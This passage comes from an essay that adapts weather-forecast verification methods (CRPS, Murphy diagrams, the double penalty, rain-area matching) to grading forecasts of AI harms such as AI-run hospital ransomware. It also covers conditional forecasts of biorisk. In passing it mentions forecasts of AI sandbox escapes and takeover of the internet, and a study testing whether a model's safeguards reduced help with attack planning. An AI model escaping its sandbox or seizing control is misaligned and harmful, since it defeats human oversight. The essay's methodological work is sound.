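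A forecaster who gave the catastrophe zero probability would get an infinite logarithmic penalty if it happened, and no number of later successes could make up for it. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), whether to penalize such forecasts harshly or leniently depends on what the forecasts are for. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) recommend using several scores because no single one measures everything.

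### From categories to amounts

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does away with categories by treating every possible amount as a threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast chance that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is z or less and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} at each z and adds up the results over all values of z. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

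Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of $1 million in damage and a 50% chance of $100 million, and the damage is $10 million. F(z) is 0.5 between the two predicted amounts, so the squared error there is 0.25. The range from $1 million to $10 million adds 0.25 × $9 million = $2.25 million to the score, and the range from $10 million to $100 million adds 0.25 × $90 million = $22.5 million, for a total of $24.75 million. Most of this comes from the higher prediction, although both predictions were wrong by a factor of ten.

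Measuring forecast errors in dollars is a problem for AI harms, which could range from thousands of dollars to trillions. If actual damage is $1 billion, a warner who predicted $10 billion is $9 billion too high, while a sceptic who predicted $1 million is $999 million too low. The warner's error is about nine times as large, even though the warner was wrong by a factor of ten and the sceptic by a factor of a thousand. Scoring by dollar error generally favours low forecasts, because a forecast can't be too low by more than the actual damage but can be too high by any amount.

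The usual solution is to take the logarithm of every forecast and outcome before scoring. In base 10, the warner's error is then 1 and the sceptic's is 3. In the example with two possible amounts, each side now contributes 0.25. An RPS whose thresholds rise by equal factors, as in the hospital forecast, already approximates this method.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared scores on the ordinary and logarithmic scales for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, which also grow by multiplication. It covered seven models in 32 European locations from March 2021 to December 2022. Models scored worst on the ordinary scale when they predicted a further rise after cases had peaked, while the logarithmic scale penalized them more for missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. The average rankings differed considerably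 between the two scales, although a forecast combining many models came first on both. If AI incidents also start small and multiply, the logarithmic scale would give more credit to people who notice the growth early.

Using this scale is a value judgement, because a tenfold error gets the same penalty whether the damage was $10,000 or $10 billion. That may seem reasonable to someone who wants to know how well a forecaster understands the growth of a harm, but probably not to someone who cares about the total harm, since the error on the larger figure involves a million times as much money. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting logarithmic scores alongside the ordinary ones, which seems right for AI too.

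Zero has no logarithm, so graders usually add a small amount to every number first. If they add $1, confusing no damage with $1 million gets the same penalty as confusing $1 million with $1 trillion. If they add $1 million, the first error gets a penalty of only 0.3 and the second gets 5.7. Adding $1 million is much better for a threat model about catastrophes, but the grader should choose the amount before knowing the outcome. The grader should also take logarithms before calculating the CRPS because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes the score improper. In their simulated example, overconfident models then did best.

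### Giving extremes more weight

Ordinary events are so much more common than extreme ones that they usually dominate an average score. Graders who care mainly about extremes can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz

The function w(z) gives the importance of each threshold. For example, it could be 1 for amounts above $1 billion and 0 below that. The RPS can be weighted the same way, by multiplying each threshold's penalty by its weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the alarmed forecast's penalty rises from 0.89 to 2.28, while the dismissive forecast's stays at 0.73. As with the FIRM score, giving extremes more weight increases the penalty for predicting an extreme that doesn't happen.

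*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) uses this score to compare two weather models, the AI model GraphCast and a detailed physical model called HRRR. It covers forecasts of six-hour rainfall up to 48 hours ahead at weather stations across the United States, over 32 months from January 2022. Each model gave only one amount per location, so the paper treats its predictions for the surrounding area as a range of possible amounts. Over areas of similar size, HRRR had the better CRPS at every lead time. When the score counted only thresholds within the heaviest 1% of rainfall for each station, HRRR was better only at short lead times.

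The weight has to depend on the threshold and not on the outcome, because weighting by outcome makes the score improper. Suppose a grader tries to emphasise the cases that matter most by counting years with a disaster a hundred times as much as other years. A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance is 1% then gets the best expected score by claiming about 50%, because (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99) is about 0.5.

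### Grading only after a disaster

People often look at forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, Italian prosecutors put seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if graders check forecasts only after disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. An honest forecaster then has to choose between giving good forecasts and getting a good grade.

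They showed the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, which averaged 0 and had a standard deviation of 1. The *perfect* forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about each outcome. The *unconditional* forecaster knew only the long-run distribution and gave the same forecast every time. The *extremist* knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
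|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but would look like the best of the three if we scored only the highest 5%. The last column includes every outcome but only thresholds above the same cutoff, and the extremist again comes last.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that adapted to changing conditions gave the best growth forecasts over the whole period, but a simpler model with fixed settings did better in quarters with growth below 0.1%. Stranger still, in quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. The paper also discusses work by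 Denrell and Fang, who found that economists who did well on extreme outcomes in a Wall Street Journal survey tended to do worse overall.

A journalist who waits for an AI disaster and then looks for people who predicted it will find many who predict one every year. To judge them fairly, the journalist would also need to count the years when they predicted a disaster and none happened.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, suggests grouping forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. For example, a grader can collect all the events that someone gave a 10% chance and check whether about one in ten occurred. *Seasonal Verification Part 3* does this for the Climate Prediction Center's forecasts. Above-normal temperatures occurred about half the time when forecasters gave them a 37% chance, so those probabilities were too low. The same check would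 work for AI forecasts, though it needs many forecasts with similar probabilities.

### What a quiet record shows

The opposite mistake is to examine only the quiet years. In any year without a disaster, the forecaster who gave the lowest chance gets the best score, even if that chance was much too low. Tichy gives a similar example from a supermarket. Any sensible sales forecast for an item on the shelves is above zero, so the forecast for every item that nobody bought looks too high, even if all the forecasts were perfect.

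Grading every year of a record is fair even if all the years happen to be quiet, whereas picking out only the quiet years is biased. But a quiet record may provide very little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose a rare harm doesn't occur for three years. A forecaster who put the chance of it at 0.1% a year gave three quiet years a probability of 0.999³, or 99.7%, and one who put it at 5% gave them a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. The record favours the first forecaster by the ratio of these probabilities, which is only 1.16.

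| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of three quiet years | How strongly three quiet years favour 0.1% instead | Quiet years needed to favour 0.1% by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 1.03 | About 330 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 1.16 | About 60 |
| 10% | 72.9% | 1.37 | About 29 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.0 | About 5 |

Someone who began by thinking that 0.1% and 5% were equally plausible should now favour 0.1% by about 54 to 46, which hardly refutes the person who said 5%. But the same three years are fairly strong evidence against someone who said 50%. The higher the claimed probability, the faster a quiet record counts against it, so a warner can't dismiss every quiet record as meaningless.

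Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade shows how slowly evidence can accumulate. Taken as exactly 10% and spread evenly, it is about 1% a year. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favour a forecaster who said 0.1% a year over one who said 1% by a factor of only 1.1. The yearly chance may also change as AI systems become more capable. If a forecaster expects most of the danger to come from later systems, the early years will hardly test that forecast.

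The logarithmic score gives this measure of evidence. Over the three quiet years, the forecaster who said 5% has a total penalty of 0.154 and the one who said 0.1% has 0.003. The difference is 0.151, and raising *e* to that power gives 1.16 again. The same calculation works for the three forecasts of damage by AI agents, where the outcome favours the alarmed forecaster over the dismissive one by a factor of 15/10, or 1.5, which is also weak evidence.

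Threshold weighting can't make up for the missing evidence. If no outcome reaches the thresholds that count, the weighted CRPS depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to such extremes, and the forecaster who gave less gets the better score. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes, comparing a forecast that allowed for some of those extremes with one that didn't. As they raised the threshold beyond what the samples usually contained, their statistical tests increasingly favoured the forecast that ignored the extremes. A forecaster's probabilities for smaller incidents are easier to test because those incidents happen more often. But the results are only indirect evidence about catastrophes, since two forecasters who agree about small incidents can disagree completely about large ones.

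### Comparing forecasts for every user

The scores described so far can rank the same forecasts differently, so someone could pick the score that favours their side. A *Murphy diagram* makes this harder by showing the results for every possible user of the forecast. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposed it and named it after Allan Murphy. The diagram uses the cost-loss model again, with θ for the ratio of cost to loss (1 − α in the FIRM score). If the loss would be 1 unit, the penalty is θ for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − θ for a loss that a precaution would have prevented.

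The diagram plots the average penalty for every θ between 0 and 1. This table gives five points from the diagram for the three forecasts of damage by AI agents. Each penalty shown is the sum of the penalties at the three damage thresholds, assuming that the user can take a separate precaution at each threshold, with the same θ and the same possible loss.

| Cost of precaution as a share of the loss (θ) | Alarmed | Dismissive | Moderate |
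|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose each precaution costs a company 20% of the loss it would prevent. The alarmed forecast gives a chance above 20% at every threshold, so the company takes all three precautions, two of them unnecessarily, for a penalty of 0.40. With the dismissive forecast, it takes none and suffers a preventable loss, for a penalty of 0.80. With the moderate forecast, it takes the first two, one of them unnecessarily, for a penalty of 0.20.

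At 10% the dismissive forecast does best. Its 15% chance of more than $1 million in damage is enough to justify a precaution costing 10% of the loss, so the company takes the one precaution it needed and no others. A forecast can be badly wrong about the probabilities and still lead some users to the right decision.

Each forecaster's RPS is twice the area under their curve. Ranking by RPS therefore gives equal weight to users with every value of θ. A grader who thinks most precautions against AI harms are cheap could instead give more weight to the left side of the diagram.

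If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well for every user. For yes/no events, Ehm and colleagues show that this forecaster also does at least as well on every proper score. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better on some proper scores. In this example, even the moderate forecast isn't the best everywhere, since the dismissive forecast is better at 10% and the alarmed one is better at 90%.

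Ehm and colleagues also draw 95% confidence bands around the difference between two curves, to show where it might be due to chance. With only a few AI outcomes to grade, those bands would usually be too wide to show which forecast is better. A reader who knows roughly what a precaution would cost could still use the diagram to see which forecast would have served them better in the cases so far.

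## Separating errors of size from errors of timing and place

All the scores so far compare a forecast with what happened in the period and place it named. If the harm comes slightly later or somewhere else, the forecast can score worse than one that predicted nothing. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) gives the example of a storm forecast 10 km from where it occurred, which counts as a false alarm at the forecast location and a miss at the actual one. Pic and colleagues point out that a shift in time has the same effect.

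Suppose a warner predicts that AI-run attacks will cost hospitals $100 million in 2027 and nothing in 2028. A sceptic predicts no cost in either year, and a hedger predicts $50 million in each. The attacks come in 2028 and cost $100 million.

| | 2027 | 2028 | Total error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | $0 | $100 million | | |
| **Warner** | $100 million | $0 | $200 million | $100 million |
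| **Sceptic** | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $71 million |
| **Hedger** | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |

The warner was right about the mechanism and the amount but ranks last on both measures. The result would be the same if the columns were hospitals and water companies instead of 2027 and 2028, and the attackers had chosen the other sector.

In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify*, Goeber and Wilson find the same pattern for a band of rain and calculate how far off a forecast can be before it scores worse than the alternatives. Applied to a harm that continues steadily for a year, their formula scores the warner above the hedger only if the harm starts less than three months late, and above the sceptic only if it starts less than six months late. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) raises the same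 question for probability forecasts and calls for more study of what that limit depends on.

The double penalty favours vague forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that AI weather models trained to minimise squared error learn to make unrealistically smooth forecasts. *Varda-single-1.0* (Pennino, Zanetta and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a new Swiss model, which spreads thunderstorm rain too evenly. People who write about AI can get the same advantage by predicting "some disruption over the next few years". Goeber and Wilson defend sharper forecasts, arguing that a model that puts heavy rain in slightly the wrong place could get it right next time, while a model that only produces drizzle might never predict a downpour.

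The simplest remedy is to accept near misses. The thunderstorm paper counts a storm as a hit if it comes within a window about 33 km wide. *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (Haiden and Lledó, 2023) describes the *fractions skill score*, which compares the share of points with heavy rain in the forecast and in the observations, using neighbourhoods of several sizes. Someone grading AI forecasts could use windows of one, three and five years. But a wider window makes lucky hits more likely. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 27% chance of happening within three years, so the reference forecast needs the same window. Windows also don't show how much of an error comes from the size of the event.

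### Moving the forecast onto the event

In 2000 Elizabeth Ebert and J. L. McBride published the *contiguous rain area* (CRA) method for separating the two kinds of error. Ebert writes in *CRA (entity-based) verification* that the method puts numbers on what people notice when they compare two rain maps by eye.

The grader picks a rainfall threshold, such as 20 mm a day, and outlines the areas above it on the forecast map and on the observed map. The grader then slides the forecast rain across the map until it fits the observed rain as well as possible, usually by minimising the mean squared error (MSE). The distance moved is the location error. The original error then splits into three parts:

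total MSE = displacement + volume + pattern

displacement = total MSE − MSE after the shift

volume = (F − X)²

pattern = MSE after the shift − volume

F is the average forecast rain after the shift, and X is the average observed rain. The pattern part is the remaining error, such as differences in the storm's detailed shape.

Ebert's *Verification of Precipitation Areas* gives two Australian examples. In February 2001, a model forecast heavy rain on the east coast slightly over one degree of latitude and longitude northwest of where it fell. Moving the forecast to the right place roughly halved the root mean square error. Displacement accounted for 70.9% of the error, pattern for 28.5% and volume for 0.7%. In November 2000, a short-range radar forecast placed a severe storm near Sydney about 13 km too far southwest and made it too large, with too much rain. Volume accounted for only 9% of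 that error, and displacement and pattern made up most of the rest.

The same calculation works for a harm spread over time. This made-up forecast of AI-run fraud, in millions of dollars per quarter, was six months early and double the actual amount.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2028 | Q2 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Forecast after the shift** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
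| **Observed** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The total MSE is 1,433, and shifting the forecast by two quarters reduces it to 300. Displacement therefore accounts for 1,133, or 79% of the error. The average forecast was 20 and the average observed loss was 10, so volume accounts for (20 − 10)² = 100, or 7%. Pattern accounts for the remaining 200, or 14%.

However, the shifted forecast has exactly the right shape but doubles every figure. The volume part compares only the averages, so most of the size error ends up under "pattern". A grader who reported that 7% of the error came from size would seriously understate the size error. For AI harms, it is better to use the method to find the shift and then compare the totals directly, here $120 million against $60 million.

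### Overestimates and false alarms

Ebert and McBride also sort whole events into six categories, according to how far the forecast misplaced the rain and whether it predicted too little or too much.

| | Forecast too little | About right | Forecast too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close** | Underestimate | Hit | Overestimate |
| **Far** | Missed event | Missed location | False alarm |

Rain that was not forecast also counts as a missed event, and forecast rain that fell nowhere counts as a false alarm. For daily rain, "close" meant within one effective radius of the rain system and no more than 5 degrees away. "About right" meant the heaviest rain was within one category of the forecast.

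About half of the Australian model's forecasts were hits, and its most common error was a missed location. It did worse on the heaviest rain, over 100 mm a day, usually because it predicted too little. Only 12% of those events were in the "far" row. A table with only hits, misses and false alarms wouldn't have shown that the model needed to improve its amounts rather than its locations.

Here is the same table for a made-up warning, issued in January 2026, that an AI agent will carry out a $100 million ransomware attack on an American hospital in 2027. Each cell gives an outcome that would put the warning in that cell.

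| | Forecast too little | About right | Forecast too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close** | **Underestimate:** a $2 billion attack in 2027 | **Hit:** an $80 million attack in 2027 | **Overestimate:** a $2 million attack in 2027 |
| **Far** | **Missed event:** a $2 billion attack in 2033 | **Missed location:** an $80 million attack in 2033 | **False alarm:** a $2 million attack in 2033, or none at all |

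A threat model that is right about the mechanism but predicts far too much harm is an overestimate. Under yes/no grading, it would have to count as either a hit or a false alarm. If the year to September 2027 brings more sandbox escapes but no takeover of the internet, Amodei's warning would also be an overestimate. The chip-access prediction that the State of AI Report marked as a miss in 2019 looks more like a missed location, since chips became central to the trade dispute by 2022.

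The table needs a definition of "close" that fits AI. The mechanism always has to match, because an employee stealing hospital records doesn't confirm a warning about autonomous agents, whatever the date. Ebert and McBride's rule allows more error for larger rain systems, and forecasts about the distant future should likewise be allowed more error in timing. One reasonable rule is to allow a delay of up to half the time between the forecast and its deadline. The hospital warning was made two years before its deadline, so an attack in 2028 would still be close. For place, a grader could accept another sector if the forecaster's reasoning applies equally well there. An argument based on old software and an urgent need to restore service might apply to water companies, but probably not to banks.

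The limits should also have some connection to causes. In *Object-Based Verification of Precipitation Forecasts. Part II*, Davis, Brown and Bullock matched forecast and observed rain systems only if their average times were within three hours of each other, which kept both in the same part of the daily weather cycle. They also required the durations to be within a factor of two, because systems that last very different lengths of time may develop differently. They measured times and locations separately and found that the model's rain systems typically came one to two hours late. Someone grading an AI threat model could similarly reject a match if the attackers used a method that the forecaster's argument doesn't cover.

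The range of errors counted as "about right" should be narrower for AI than for rain. If each threshold is ten times the last, a forecast of $1.1 million and an outcome of $99 million fall in neighbouring categories, although the outcome is ninety times the forecast. A limit of a factor of three in either direction would be stricter and still realistic.

The grader also needs a minimum size for an event to count. The rain method has one built in, since rain below the chosen threshold isn't part of any rain area. Without a minimum, a defender of the hospital warning could find an AI agent that locked one receptionist's computer for an hour and reclassify the false alarm as an overestimate. The overestimate cell also has no upper limit, so it includes forecasts that were five times too high and others that were a million times too high. The grader should report the size of the error next to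 the cell.

### Measuring the size error

A later method, *SAL* (Wernli, Paulat and colleagues, 2008), scores the size error separately. It compares forecast and observed rain in a fixed region, such as a river catchment, without matching individual storms. Its three scores are all 0 for a perfect forecast.

- *Structure* is positive if the forecast rain areas are too large or too flat, and negative if they are too small or too peaked.
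- *Amplitude* measures whether the forecast had too much or too little rain in total.
- *Location* measures how far the forecast was from the observed centre of the rain, and whether the rain areas were too scattered or too close together.

Wernli and colleagues tested two models on four years of daily rain in Germany. The detailed regional model had a median structure score near zero, while the coarser global model had a strongly positive one because its rain areas were too large or too flat. The idea of structure is useful for AI harms even where the formula isn't. One attack that does $1 billion of damage and a thousand attacks that do $1 million each do the same total damage, but people would prepare for them differently.

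Amplitude is the obvious candidate for grading magnitude. Weniger and Friederichs (2016), in *Using the SAL technique for spatial verification of cloud processes*, give the formula, with F for the average forecast amount and X for the average observed amount:

amplitude = (F − X) / (0.5 × (F + X))

A forecast that is ten times too high scores (10 − 1) / (0.5 × 11) = 1.64. The alternative is a logarithmic ratio, log₁₀(F/X).

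| Forecast too high by a factor of | Amplitude | Logarithmic ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.996 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 6 |

Amplitude cannot go above 2, so a hundredfold error and a millionfold error get almost the same score. This matters little for total rainfall over a region, where such errors are rare, but AI forecasts can easily be that far off. Bosse and colleagues compared a percentage error of the same form with the logarithmic error and found that the two agree well only for errors up to a factor of two or three.

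Space scientists have a similar problem with the electrons trapped around the Earth, whose numbers can differ by several orders of magnitude from one place to another. In *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, Morley, Brito and Welling wanted a measure that treats a forecast of double the result and a forecast of half the result as equally wrong. Ordinary percentage errors don't do this. A forecast of 1,000 when the result is 500 has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 500 when the result is 1,000 has an error of only 50%. If we instead divide each forecast by its result and take the base-10 logarithm, we get +0.30 and −0.30.

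Morley and colleagues summarise many forecasts by the median error instead of the mean, so that one wild error doesn't distort the summary. If a forecaster's last five warnings were too high by factors of 2, 5, 10, 40 and 100,000, the median error is a factor of 10. Keeping the sign of each error also shows whether someone usually predicts too much or too little. The ratio of predicted to actual harm is undefined when no harm occurs, but the event table already counts that result as a false alarm, so the grader only needs ratios for events that match a forecast.

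### Small or late

Shifting a forecast in time is straightforward after a wave of harm has come and gone. It is much harder while the harm is still growing. Suppose a threat model from 2024 said that the yearly damage from some kind of AI-run attack would double every six months and reach $100 million in 2027. The actual figure for 2027 is $25 million. That is a quarter of the predicted size, but it is also exactly what the threat model predicted for 2026, so the forecast could be one year early. In general:

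implied delay = doubling time × log₂(predicted amount / observed amount)

The answer depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the threat model assumed that damage doubles every two years, the same $25 million would imply a delay of four years. The AI 2027 project's pace multiplier has the same weakness, because it treats every shortfall as a delay.

Growth could also be slower than predicted. Bosse and colleagues show that for exponential growth from a known starting point, the logarithmic error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Damage in this example started at about $1.6 million in 2024. The threat model predicted six doublings by 2027, but damage doubled only four times, or once every nine months. The 2027 figure therefore has at least three explanations, which imply very different futures.

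| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Implied delay in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original forecast** | $100 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion | |
| **Late:** same growth, a year behind | $25 million | $100 million | $400 million | 1 year |
| **Slow:** doubles every nine months | $25 million | $63 million | $159 million | 1 year 8 months |
| **Small:** no further growth | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | 3 years |

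All three fit the 2027 figure perfectly, so that figure can't favour one over another.

A second observation helps because the implied delay changes differently under each explanation. It stays at one year if the harm is just late, grows by four months each year if growth is slow, and grows by a full year each year if the harm has stopped growing. A figure of $25 million for 2028 would be strong evidence that the harm is not just late, since in that case we would expect $100 million.

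Two observations often won't be enough to tell late from slow. The predictions for 2028 are $100 million and $63 million, and estimates of AI damage could easily be off by more than that difference. The predictions for 2029, $400 million and $159 million, are easier to tell apart. The counts also have to be comparable. If victims take a year to report attacks, the latest figure will always be too low and growth will seem to have slowed. Harms counted at regular intervals, such as deepfakes in successive elections, are the easiest to check this way.

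None of this works for a single sudden catastrophe, because there is no series of smaller amounts to compare with the forecast. If someone predicts that an AI system will cause a billion deaths in 2030 and nothing happens, that gives no estimate of how late the event might be.

"Only late" is a reasonable defence if the forecaster says how late and accepts the new prediction this implies. In this example, a forecaster who claims a one-year delay in 2027 has to expect about $100 million of damage in 2028. If the damage is $30 million instead, the implied delay has grown to almost two years, and the forecaster shouldn't be able to defend the forecast again by claiming a longer delay. If the date can keep moving, no result would count against the forecast.

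The grader can prevent this by scoring the original and revised forecasts separately, each at its own deadline, as with Carlsmith's two estimates. A delay also matters in its own right, because a company that spent heavily in 2026 to prepare for an attack that came in 2030 might have done better to wait for cheaper and more effective defences.

### Deciding which events match

Before measuring any shift, someone has to decide which event the forecast was about. This can be difficult even for rain. Ebert tried two ways of matching a 30-minute forecast of a Sydney storm to the radar image. Minimising the squared error moved the forecast 9 km to the southwest. Maximising the overlap first moved it 7 km to the northeast, almost the opposite direction. Ebert thought the northeast shift was probably right, because it fitted the movement of the larger rain system, but called the method "only semi-objective".

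Ebert and Gallus (2009), in *Toward better understanding of the contiguous rain area (CRA) method*, tested the method on artificial forecasts with known errors. The original method couldn't match forecast and observed shapes that didn't overlap, so they modified it. The modified version found most of the known errors, but it failed when they looked only at intense rain and had moved the forecast more than 200 km. For real forecasts, the measured displacement depended somewhat on how far they let the method search.

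Wernli and colleagues' method avoids matching, but the grader still has to decide what counts as one object. Weniger and Friederichs tested the effect of this choice on satellite data. In one case, the slightest possible smoothing broke a narrow bridge in a large observed object and split it in two. The forecast hadn't changed, but its structure score went from 0.12 to 0.72. Splitting an object doesn't affect the amplitude score, because its formula uses totals for the whole region. That is a good reason to report a yearly total for AI harms as well as the results for individual incidents. Otherwise, a grader could change the result by deciding whether fifty break-ins with the same software were one attack or fifty.

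People who grade AI threat models have much more freedom than people who grade weather forecasts, because they choose from news reports instead of radar images and often already have an opinion about the forecaster. A supporter can search hundreds of incidents for the one that fits best, and accept a different sector, a later date and a looser description of the mechanism. Each concession may be reasonable, but together they can make almost any warning look nearly right. A critic can insist that an attack on a dental clinic doesn't count as an attack on a hospital, so that a warning that overestimated the harm is scored as a false alarm.

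Before looking at the incidents, the grader should write down the matching limits for time, sector, mechanism and minimum size. The grader should apply these limits equally to warners and sceptics, and hide the forecasters' names from the matchers. As with interpreting old warnings, at least two people should do the matching independently, and the grader should report any forecast that changes cell under stricter or looser limits.

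The record also has to include forecasts that match no event. Ebert warns that results from the rain method are biased towards "decent" forecasts, because a forecast that resembles no real event has no measurable location error. Suppose a forecaster made ten warnings. Two matched real events but were each three times too high, and the other eight matched nothing. The matched warnings have a respectable median size error of a factor of three, but 80% of all the warnings were false alarms.

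## Grading when safeguards or warnings changed the outcome

Sometimes people heed a warning and prevent the harm, and grading that warning as an ordinary false alarm would be unfair. But the forecaster whose eight warnings matched no actual event could claim this, and so could anyone else whose prediction failed, so the grader needs a way to check the claim.

Suppose someone predicts that AI agents will attack 1,000 hospitals next year, that 20% of those hospitals will have a certain software flaw, and that each successful attack will cost $500,000. The predicted damage is $100 million, but the actual damage is $5 million. This gap could arise in at least three ways.

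| | Hospitals attacked | Had the flaw when the warning came out | Of those, still had it when attacked | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 1,000 | 20% | 100% | $100 million |
| **Weak mechanism** | 50 | 20% | 100% | $5 million |
| **Few exposed** | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | $5 million |
| **People acted** | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | $5 million |

The damage forecast was 20 times too high in all three cases, and the grader should record that error each time. The rest of the grade should depend on why the damage was smaller. If the mechanism was weak, the warner was wrong about the attackers. If few hospitals were exposed, the warner was right about the attackers but wrong about the victims. If the hospitals fixed the flaw because of the warning, the warner was right about both and deserves credit for correctly predicting what would have happened without the fix. The size error still counts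 in that case, because a forecaster who expects people to act on a warning should predict less damage.

### Hazard and impact

Meteorologists call the wind or rain the *hazard* and the resulting injuries and damage the *impact*. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, has based its warnings on impacts since 2011, according to its *When and why do we issue warnings*. These warnings are more useful to the public than a forecast wind speed, but much harder to grade.

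The Met Office's *The importance of Evaluation for Early Warnings* (2022) explains that staff grade every amber and red warning subjectively, reviewing the timing, location and severity of the impacts. Its researchers had begun to explore objective scores, but they needed records of how the weather affected people. They can collect these from companies, public agencies, news articles and social media, but hardly anyone writes such reports to check a forecast.

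Even with perfect records, a warning that leads people to stay at home looks exaggerated afterwards, because fewer of them get hurt. The scientist suggests recording what people did as well as what happened to them. After the red warning for extreme heat in July 2022, the Met Office found that 97% of people in the area knew about the warning and 91% thought it was useful. Those figures show that the warning reached people, but not how many changed their plans because of it.

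Weather forecasters can grade a predicted hazard, such as high wind, separately from the damage it does, because people's precautions don't change the wind. This is harder with AI because safeguards often act on the hazard itself. If a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, some would-be attackers will give up. When a forecast predicts attacks on 1,000 hospitals and only 50 are attacked, the mechanism may have been weak or a safeguard may have worked.

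### Forecasts with a condition

A forecaster can prepare for this problem by making a conditional forecast, such as "without safeguard S, harm will exceed T with probability p". *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things such a forecast must specify and gives an example about a future OpenAI model.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Condition** | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use by developers before 1 June 2028, without stronger biological safeguards |
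| **Outcome and threshold** | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| **Deadline** | 1 June 2029 |
| **Scope** | Anywhere in the world |
| **Role of the model** | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the condition is false and the grader should leave the forecast out of the forecaster's average. Counting it as correct would reward people for attaching unlikely conditions to frightening predictions. The forecaster should also give a probability for the case with safeguards, so that there is still a forecast to grade.

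The gap between those two probabilities may differ from the effect of the safeguard. Suppose only companies with weak models skip safeguards. Harm would then be rare among models without safeguards, even if removing them from a strong model would be disastrous. Abaluck makes a similar distinction between conditional and counterfactual forecasts. Counterfactual forecasts of how a given rule would change the risk are more useful for choosing a policy, but they depend heavily on the details of the rule.

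*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) reached several specified abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the questions were about 2028 and that some added safeguards as a further condition. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be only weak evidence about which number is more accurate, favouring 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of 1.01.

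### Testing the prevention claim

One better test than waiting is to compare a group that has the safeguard with a group that doesn't. Nobody could ethically do this with a real biological attack, but researchers can test an earlier step. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked non-experts to write attack plans with and without an unreleased Amazon model. For radiological weapons, the model's help exceeded a limit the researchers had set beforehand. Amazon then retrained the model and improved its filters, and in a second test the model's help no longer exceeded the limit. This is good evidence that the safeguards reduced help with planning, but not that they stopped an attack.

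Another method uses safeguards that people adopt at different times. In this made-up example, two groups of hospitals install the same safeguard six months apart. The table shows successful attacks.

| | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, protected from January 2027** | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| **Group B, protected from July 2027** | 40 | 36 | 9 |

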